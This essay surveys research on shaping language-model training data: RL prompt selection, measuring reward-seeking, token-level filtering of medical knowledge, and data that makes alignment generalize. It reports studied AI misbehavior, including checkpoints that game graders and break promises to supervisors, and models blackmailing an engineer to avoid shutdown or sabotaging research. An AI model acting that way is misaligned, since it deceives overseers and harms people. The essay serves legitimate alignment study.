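The developer controls the data in reinforcement learning mainly by choosing the prompts. A prompt teaches the model something only if the model's responses to it earn different rewards. When all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models on only correct or only incorrect responses, and turned off reward normalization because it would have removed the whole learning signal.

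How often this happens depends on the model's success rate and the size of the group:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no difference in reward | Groups of 64 with no difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | practically none |

If a model objects to false statements 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight responses contain no objection, so raising the reward for objecting has no effect on them. Sampling prompts with false statements three times as often would produce three times as many groups with an objection, but most of the computation would still be wasted. Fine-tuning on some examples of corrections first would usually take less computation. If that raised the rate to 10%, more than half of the groups would contain an objection.

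The wording around a question can greatly affect how well a model answers it. Liu and colleagues gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B five mathematics tests with and without prompt templates. It averaged 38.2% with the question alone, 26.5% with the template its developers had designed, and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When a template suppresses a model's abilities in this way, reinforcement learning first has to rebuild them.

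Dropping uninformative prompts may explain much of GRPO's success. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) analyzed GRPO's components and found that its main advantage came from discarding prompts on which every response was wrong, rather than from normalizing the reward. RAFT, a simple method that trains only on responses with a positive reward, was competitive with both GRPO and PPO. They also propose Reinforce-Rej, which drops prompts whose responses are all wrong or all right. It was more stable and drifted less from the starting model relative to its performance gain.

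When every response to a prompt is wrong, the effect on training depends on the algorithm. If the algorithm doesn't subtract a group average, a reward of −1 for each wrong answer makes all of them less likely but doesn't show the model what to write instead. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so those responses get a weight of zero, which is the same as removing them from the batch. Selection and weighting are equivalent here, as they are in DataFlex's account, but selection saves less computation than in SFT because the model usually has to write the responses before anyone knows that the prompt was useless. Some training programs therefore select prompts by difficulty, keeping those within a target range.

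Prompts also determine which situations the reward applies to. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Its developers suspected that too few training prompts contained false assumptions, so adding more might have helped. The model also hedged too much, even on questions with a clear answer. The developers attributed this partly to the reward, because they had told labelers to favor epistemic humility. Rewarding hedging less might have helped. They expected that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model fails would greatly reduce both problems.

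Other behavior needed little coverage in the training data. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in other languages, although it often replied in English. Training on ordinary requests did not, however, teach it to question a premise.

### More environments, more reward-seeking?

An environment in reinforcement learning is a task together with its grader. Adding varied environments should help a model learn skills that work beyond the training tasks. But figuring out what the grader rewards and doing that also works in every environment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asked a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained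 stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The essay *Physics of RL* explores this question with a simplified mathematical model. In each environment, the language model either reasons about the grader (reward-seeking) or uses a task-specific skill. Whichever earns more reward becomes more common, and both improve with practice. Reward-seeking can win out if it improves faster, or if it earns more from the start and the task-specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also carry over between environments. The rarer it was before training, the more environments it needs to become dominant.

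A hypothetical example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of 100,000 responses, and in each environment the model needs 1,000 of them to learn a task-specific skill that works as well as reasoning about the grader. With 10 environments, the model learns all the skills within 10,000 responses, so reward-seeking has an advantage for only the first tenth of training. With 100 environments, it has an advantage until the end. If reward-seeking transfers between environments, each environment also strengthens it in all the others.

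The essay's result holds only if reward-seeking earns more reward on average at first and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. Its author calls several of the simplifying assumptions unrealistic. A commenter points out that arithmetic also generalizes well, so transfer isn't unique to reward-seeking. More variety should favor any strategy that works widely, including the ones developers hope for.

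*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. A developer who adds environments to make good behavior generalize may therefore strengthen an unwanted general strategy.

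Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that pursues a high score behaves like one that tries to do the task well. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of a model on synthetic articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the rate for the second. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference.

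The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed near zero when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

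The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the figures for how often the model broke its promise:

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Earlier checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
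|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

When the model expected honesty to be rewarded, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the earlier one. An evaluation that looked like a test of honesty could therefore rank the late checkpoint as more honest. Putting more weight on honesty in the reward might similarly produce a model that is honest where it expects someone to grade its honesty.

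To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues tested models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed graders had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Another such model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit only weakly.

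The o3 experiment compares stages of a single run without varying the number of environments, so it can't confirm the prediction about variety. The growth in reward-seeking also may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell whether the length of training, the variety of tasks or something else explains the different results.

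## Is unwanted material better removed or ignored by the loss?

If a developer wants a model not to learn about a subject, removing the relevant words from the training text works better than keeping them with zero loss weight. Both work better than dropping whole documents. Removal is less clearly the right choice for a behavior such as toxic language, because a model trained on toxic text can be easier to steer away from producing it.

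The main comparison comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to keep language models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models as small as theirs would hardly have shown any.

### Dropping, hiding and masking

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The doctor prescribed amoxicillin for her pneumonia, so her brother drove to the pharmacy." Document filtering drops the page if a classifier labels it medical. Token removal keeps the page but replaces "amoxicillin" and "pneumonia" with a placeholder that is excluded from the loss. Loss masking leaves the page intact and sets the token weight m to zero for those two words.

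| Method | Model reads the medical words | Model learns to predict them | Model trains on the rest of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | No | No | No |
| Token removal | No | No | Yes |
| Loss masking | Yes | No | Yes |

Developers already combine deletion with redaction. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content out of a pretraining corpus and redacting sensitive personal information throughout the corpus.

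Removal and masking need a label for every token. To get these labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine in an existing model and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with some medical activation, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". Running this procedure on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it. On web pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, where 1 would mean it found every medical token and flagged nothing else.

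Only about 23% of documents contained no medical words. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical, so dropping those documents also removed a lot of harmless text. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens gave a lower loss on biology than filtering documents did.

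### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They measured each model's loss on medical text and calculated how many times more computation it had used than an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. For the largest models, this factor was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. They plot the result for loss masking without stating a number, but report that filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents at every model size. The factor grew with model size under every method.

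The 7,000 figure probably relies on some extrapolation. These models were trained on a number of tokens roughly proportional to their size, so computation grew with about the square of the parameter count. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the computation would have about 22 million parameters, smaller than any model in the comparison. The factor of 30 corresponds to a model with about 330 million parameters, well inside the tested range.

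Loss on medical words also overstates how well masking keeps medical knowledge out of a model. A model that was never trained to output "amoxicillin" will give the word a very low probability, even if it has learned something about what the drug is for. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with little or no drop in scores on other subjects.

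The open-ended answers were also much worse, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. According to the main text, token filtering made answers to health questions 4 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct. The figure caption gives factors of 3 for coherence and relevance and up to 20 for correctness. The "up to" might mean that 20 applies only to the worse of the two token methods, but it doesn't explain why the caption's factor for coherence and relevance is smaller. The results support a 10- to 20-fold drop in correctness, and the answers themselves leave little doubt that the drop was large. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

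Filtering has to start early. Models trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run, then with masking, showed a slowdown about ten times smaller than models trained with masking throughout.

It is unclear whether the slowdown would keep growing in much larger models. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) lends some support to this concern, since it found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. That finding is an argument against strict quality filters, but the same ability could help a model learn unwanted facts from the little that a filter misses.

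### How much retraining brings the knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on medical text. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. They used RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of medical text toward a random direction while trying to preserve its representations of other text.

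They then fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. The unlearned model started with a far higher loss than the others, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps.

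*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated part of this test with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. It also added a method with what amounts to a negative loss weight, in which every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text were followed by one step that raised the loss on the most medical of the removed documents. The table shows the results for the largest models. The last two columns show how much harder the correct answers to test questions became to predict, compared with an unfiltered model.

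| Method | PubMed tokens needed to recover | Relative to document filtering | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

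Token removal again resisted retraining better than document filtering, but only by a factor of 2.2, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of nearly nine. The models in the two studies differ in size, optimizer and amount of filtered text. Token removal also did about 2.4 times as much damage as document filtering in medicine and 2.3 times as much in biology, which gives little support to the idea that it is more precise. This experiment can't confirm the advantage of filtering over unlearning, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered text.

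Suppression during pretraining required by far the most retraining. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters to 20 times as many at 1.03 billion. Removed documents can therefore still be useful as examples of text the model should predict poorly.

Even so, two million tokens is very little text for someone who wants to undo the protection. The 100,000 tokens needed after document filtering equal about twenty research papers. That is too little to teach a model medicine, so much of the recovery in loss probably comes from learning how PubMed papers are written.

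Filtering looks much stronger in tests of factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous biology, leaving out those that other models could answer from the choices alone.

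The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles disabled those safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

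### What a masked token still teaches

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a model trained with loss masking needed less than a quarter as much retraining as one trained with token removal. A likely reason is that a masked token still serves as context for later tokens, even though the model isn't trained to predict it. In the sentence about amoxicillin, the model still processes the drug's name before predicting "pharmacy." If it learns to use the name as a clue, the gradient of the loss on "pharmacy" changes how it represents the drug. Over many documents, it can learn that amoxicillin goes with prescriptions, infections and pharmacies without learning to write the word.

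Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separate the two roles by using one text as context and another as the prediction target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;c,y)=\sum_i -\log p_\theta(y_i\mid c_{<i})$$

In ordinary training, the same text serves as both context and target. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in the context, the target, or both, then measured the trained model's loss on clean text. Some replacements were random, and others were plausible words chosen by a small language model. Plausible replacements did less damage than random ones when used as targets, because they fit the preceding text. They did more damage when used as context, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a poor fit with the text that followed. This reversal appeared in three model families.

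Masking errors therefore removes the smaller part of the damage when the errors are plausible. Even when Yuan and colleagues knew exactly which tokens were wrong, masking the loss on them did not reduce the damage from plausible replacements. Flagging those tokens as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the damage.

Suppose a user says Sydney is the capital of Australia. The assistant agrees and later recommends visiting the federal parliament there. If the developer masks only the reply that accepts the claim, the model still trains on the recommendation, which makes sense only if the claim is true. The mask would have to cover every later reply that depends on the mistake.

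Developers sometimes want this side effect of masking. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) keeps risky tokens as context so that the model can respond sensibly to them without learning to generate them. For private data, the side effect is a weakness. *Surprise Masking* (2026) reports that masking improbable tokens reduces privacy risk in practice but gives no formal guarantee, because the tokens remain in the model's input.

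### Labeling bad text

The flag in Yuan and colleagues' experiment resembles an older method called conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared it with four alternatives, including filtering. They divided each document x into segments x¹ to xⁿ, which were sentences or lines of code, and used an automatic scorer to give each segment a reward R. Ordinary pretraining maximizes log π(x), the log-probability of the document. The five alternatives maximize these quantities:

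$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Filtering:}\quad & \log \pi_\theta(x)\ \text{if the average reward exceeds } t,\ \text{otherwise } 0\\[4pt]
\text{Conditional training:}\quad & \log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n)\\[4pt]
\text{Unlikelihood:}\quad & \sum_{R(x^i)>t}\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{R(x^i)\le t}\sum_j \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{\le i}_{<j})\big)\\[4pt]
\text{Reward-weighted regression:}\quad & \sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})\\[4pt]
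\text{Advantage-weighted regression:}\quad & \alpha\sum_{i,j} e^{A(x^i_j)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{\le i}_{<j})-(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big(V_\theta(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\big)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Here t is a threshold, and j runs over the tokens in a segment. In conditional training, c is a label placed before each segment that marks it as good or bad. After training, the developer starts every response with the good label. Advantage-weighted regression also trains the model to predict the reward. V is its prediction, and the advantage A is the actual reward minus V. The constant α sets the balance between terms, and β sets the strength of the weighting.

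Korbak and colleagues tested these objectives on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid revealing personal information, and to follow the standard style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training.

Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text in all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. Korbak and colleagues also measured general ability by how closely a model's output matched that of much larger OpenAI models. By this measure, filtering did worst on personal information and code style. The filtered runs had to repeat the remaining documents to keep the number of training tokens fixed, which may partly explain the weaker match.

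The two weighted objectives reduced unwanted text only slightly and still made the models noticeably less capable. In the toxicity task, R is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, so a clearly toxic sentence gets e^(−1/β) times the weight of a harmless one. At β = 1 this factor is 37%, so the model still learns a good deal from toxic text. At β = 0.1 it is nearly zero, which is close to masking the sentence and has the same drawbacks.

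Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but barely helped with the other two tasks. It lowers the probability of each bad token with a gradient of size p on the token's logit, where p is the token's current probability, so the gradient fades as the token becomes unlikely. The suppression steps in Glarou and Jaggi's method instead raise the ordinary loss, which gives a gradient of size 1 − p. This gradient is largest for tokens that are already unlikely, so it never fades by itself. This may be why such methods often damage a model when developers apply them after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi limited the damage by alternating suppression with much more ordinary training.

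Conditional training probably does well because the labels remove a conflict from the data. When the same words have both a polite and a toxic continuation, loss weights can only change how often the model produces each. Labels split this context into two, so the model can learn both continuations without trading one off against the other. But the model can still write toxic text, and anyone who can insert the bad label can prompt it to do so.

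Introducing the labels early helped on personal information, where the final score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout and 0.0018 when ordinary pretraining took up the first half of the run. Adversarial prompts still raised every model's score, with no sign of leveling off after ten rounds of attacks.

### Does a model need to see what it should avoid?

In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, models given conditional training learned from toxic text and usually did better than models trained on filtered data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should sometimes add toxic text. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data.

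They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
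| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. The benefit was large with steering and DPO but very small with SFT. A second set of prompts showed the same pattern. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10% 4chan text and rose at higher proportions.

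Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents toxicity. A model that rarely sees toxic text may represent it in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. They found that simple classifiers reading the 4chan model's internal activity identified toxic text slightly more accurately than classifiers reading the clean model's. Strong steering still raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. With weak steering, the 4chan model's loss was only 2.65.

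The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. That difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

These results seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose models became safer because they had never seen the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the developer wants to suppress. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so filtering can keep it out. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities. They require no special knowledge, so a model can still show them after the worst examples are removed.

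But filtering training data doesn't prevent a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. A model with a search tool could look up the missing information itself. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the processing of harmful text helped, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage in the prompt.

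### Refusing unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model trained with medical content filtered out can still learn to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried them on new examples of both. If a model needs to understand a subject to recognize it, filtering should have made this task harder.

Removing unwanted tokens made it easier to teach the model to refuse health questions. The model trained this way refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It did better when the models had to produce only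 a single refusal token instead of a sentence, so part of its failure may come from the way it learned to phrase refusals.

Rathi and Radford reconcile this with the findings on toxicity by proposing that the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Medical terms are largely new to a model trained with token removal, so refusing them is easy. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because it mostly combines ordinary words in hostile ways, and the model has already trained on those words in harmless text.

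The difference between removal and masking fits this explanation. A model trained with masking still receives the medical terms as context, so they don't stand out as unfamiliar, and it gained no advantage in refusing. Document filtering fits too, because the remaining documents contain many scattered medical words, which blur the boundary.

Rathi and Radford also predicted that if a filtered model recognizes medicine only as unfamiliar, it should be worse at distinguishing one medical subject from another. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 61-million-parameter models. The classifiers could separate medical from non-medical text about equally well in filtered and unfiltered models, but telling neurology from infectious disease was substantially harder with token filtering than with no filtering or document filtering. A developer therefore couldn't easily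 teach a token-filtered model to answer questions about one of these subjects and refuse the other.

This supports the explanation for medicine, but the test used only the smallest models, while the refusal results come from the largest. Rathi and Radford also didn't apply token removal to toxic text, so the other half of the explanation rests on analogy. If the explanation is right, a model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar may also refuse harmless questions about other subjects that were rare in its training data, such as an obscure board game. Their tests would probably have missed this side effect, because the ordinary requests in them were mostly about familiar things.

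Accepting a false statement is more like toxicity than like medicine in this respect. Every word in "Sydney is a lovely capital" is familiar, and only the combination is wrong. If the developer drops the ordinary dialogues in which the assistant accepts false statements, the model has fewer bad replies to imitate, but false statements won't be any less familiar to it. It still has to learn from the corrections how to recognize them.

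## What kind of added data instills a behavior that generalizes?

Added examples are more likely to change a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations when they explain why a response is right and when they vary in form. Examples that only show the right action may fix little outside the situations they depict, and sometimes they don't fix even those. Repeating such examples or raising their weight probably can't make up for the missing explanation, though the main experiments did not test this directly.

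### The same action, with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training data on a problem that Anthropic had found a year earlier. In fictional dilemmas, models from several developers sometimes acted unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In each dilemma, the model works as an agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 used the unethical method, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

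The researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. The instructions told the assistant, for example, to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. The resulting responses tended to discuss the assistant's ethics and values. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the model was trained on the responses without them. The best version of the instructions reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

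In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The assistant uses no tools and has nothing at stake, yet this data was by far the most efficient.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and discusses its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
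| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The paper's introduction gives the last result as zero, but its later figures imply about 1%. Dataset size does not explain the differences, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements.

The advice data's success depended on the last step of producing it, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no added data, so the data's topic doesn't explain its success either. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misbehavior only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

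Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions could also have changed what the assistant did. In one published excerpt, the assistant plans to document the situation and raise its concerns through proper channels. A response like this shows the model an alternative to cheating, which may be useful in itself.

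### Outside the test

Training on dilemmas like the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehavior. On an older version of these audits, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had a better overall score for misaligned behavior than models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the best score overall. A developer who trains on cases like the test may therefore lose a way of detecting the problem without solving it.

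Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. It was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

Anthropic may not have solved the general problem, despite the success of its advice data. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

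Some evidence suggests that optimizing for a test can produce improvements beyond that test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods and data that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to raise scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving general ability. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in multi-turn audits. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a method that fits the quirks of one test is less likely to do well on all of them.

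### Stories about well-behaved machines

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Its pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about machines that turn against people. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

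The researchers therefore trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other tests, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 relative to the documents alone. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

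In *Alignment Pretraining*, a separate group, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), tested the effect of such text in pretraining itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. The paper calls this upsampling, although it added millions of new documents rather than repeating existing ones.

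Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered one good and one bad action. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
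|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The filtered training data probably contained almost nothing about how an AI should act under pressure, while many of the added documents showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The good documents had just as large an effect on questions they did not cover, so the model hadn't just memorized the right answers. The bad documents had no effect on those questions.

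The models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt that called for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad documents also ended up better than the ordinary one. This resembles the earlier result in which training on toxic text from 4chan made later treatments more effective. But when the bad documents came late in training, their harm could outlast SFT and DPO.

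Much less text was nearly as effective if it came at the end of base training. After SFT and DPO, a model given 5.5 billion tokens of good documents throughout its training chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model given only 500 million tokens in the last 1% of base training. The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout and to 47% with late ones. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

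All of their test questions have the same two-option format, even those from textbooks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents' effects in situations less like the training text. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the good documents and another copy on the same amount of the bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then gave all three SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

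On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In chat tests, the good and bad documents produced similar behavior, and models trained on either did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the bad documents produced better results than the good ones. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

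OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may mainly make alignment more prominent to the model. There may also have been too little text. A lack of reasons probably isn't the explanation, because these documents did say why the AI chose as it did. Kutasov and colleagues described a particular character in detail, and their reinforcement learning also trained for harmlessness. Either difference might explain why their improvements lasted, but no experiment has separated them. Reasons seem to help a behavior generalize, but they don't guarantee that it will.

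### Questions, instructions and unused tools

Even a small difference in the form of the prompts can limit what a model learns. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and a small number of safe responses to harmful requests. Some models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house.

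The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. An even mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. A person would see the question and the instruction as the same request, but the models had only partly learned to do so.

Even without safety data, the models usually rejected a hateful claim when a user asked whether they agreed with it, but they often wrote an argument for the same claim when asked to. A developer who tested only their stated opinions would have thought them much safer than they were.

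Anthropic found a similar gap between chat and work with tools. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its reinforcement learning for harmlessness used conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the requests. Training that included these altered conversations reduced misbehavior in the agent dilemmas somewhat faster than training on the original conversations did. A developer can vary system prompts and tool descriptions in this way without writing new requests.

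### How much is too much?

The amount of data matters too. Bianchi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without any, 44 of 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, 0.5% of the training set, and 500 to 1,000 examples (2% to 5%) were enough to reduce it substantially.

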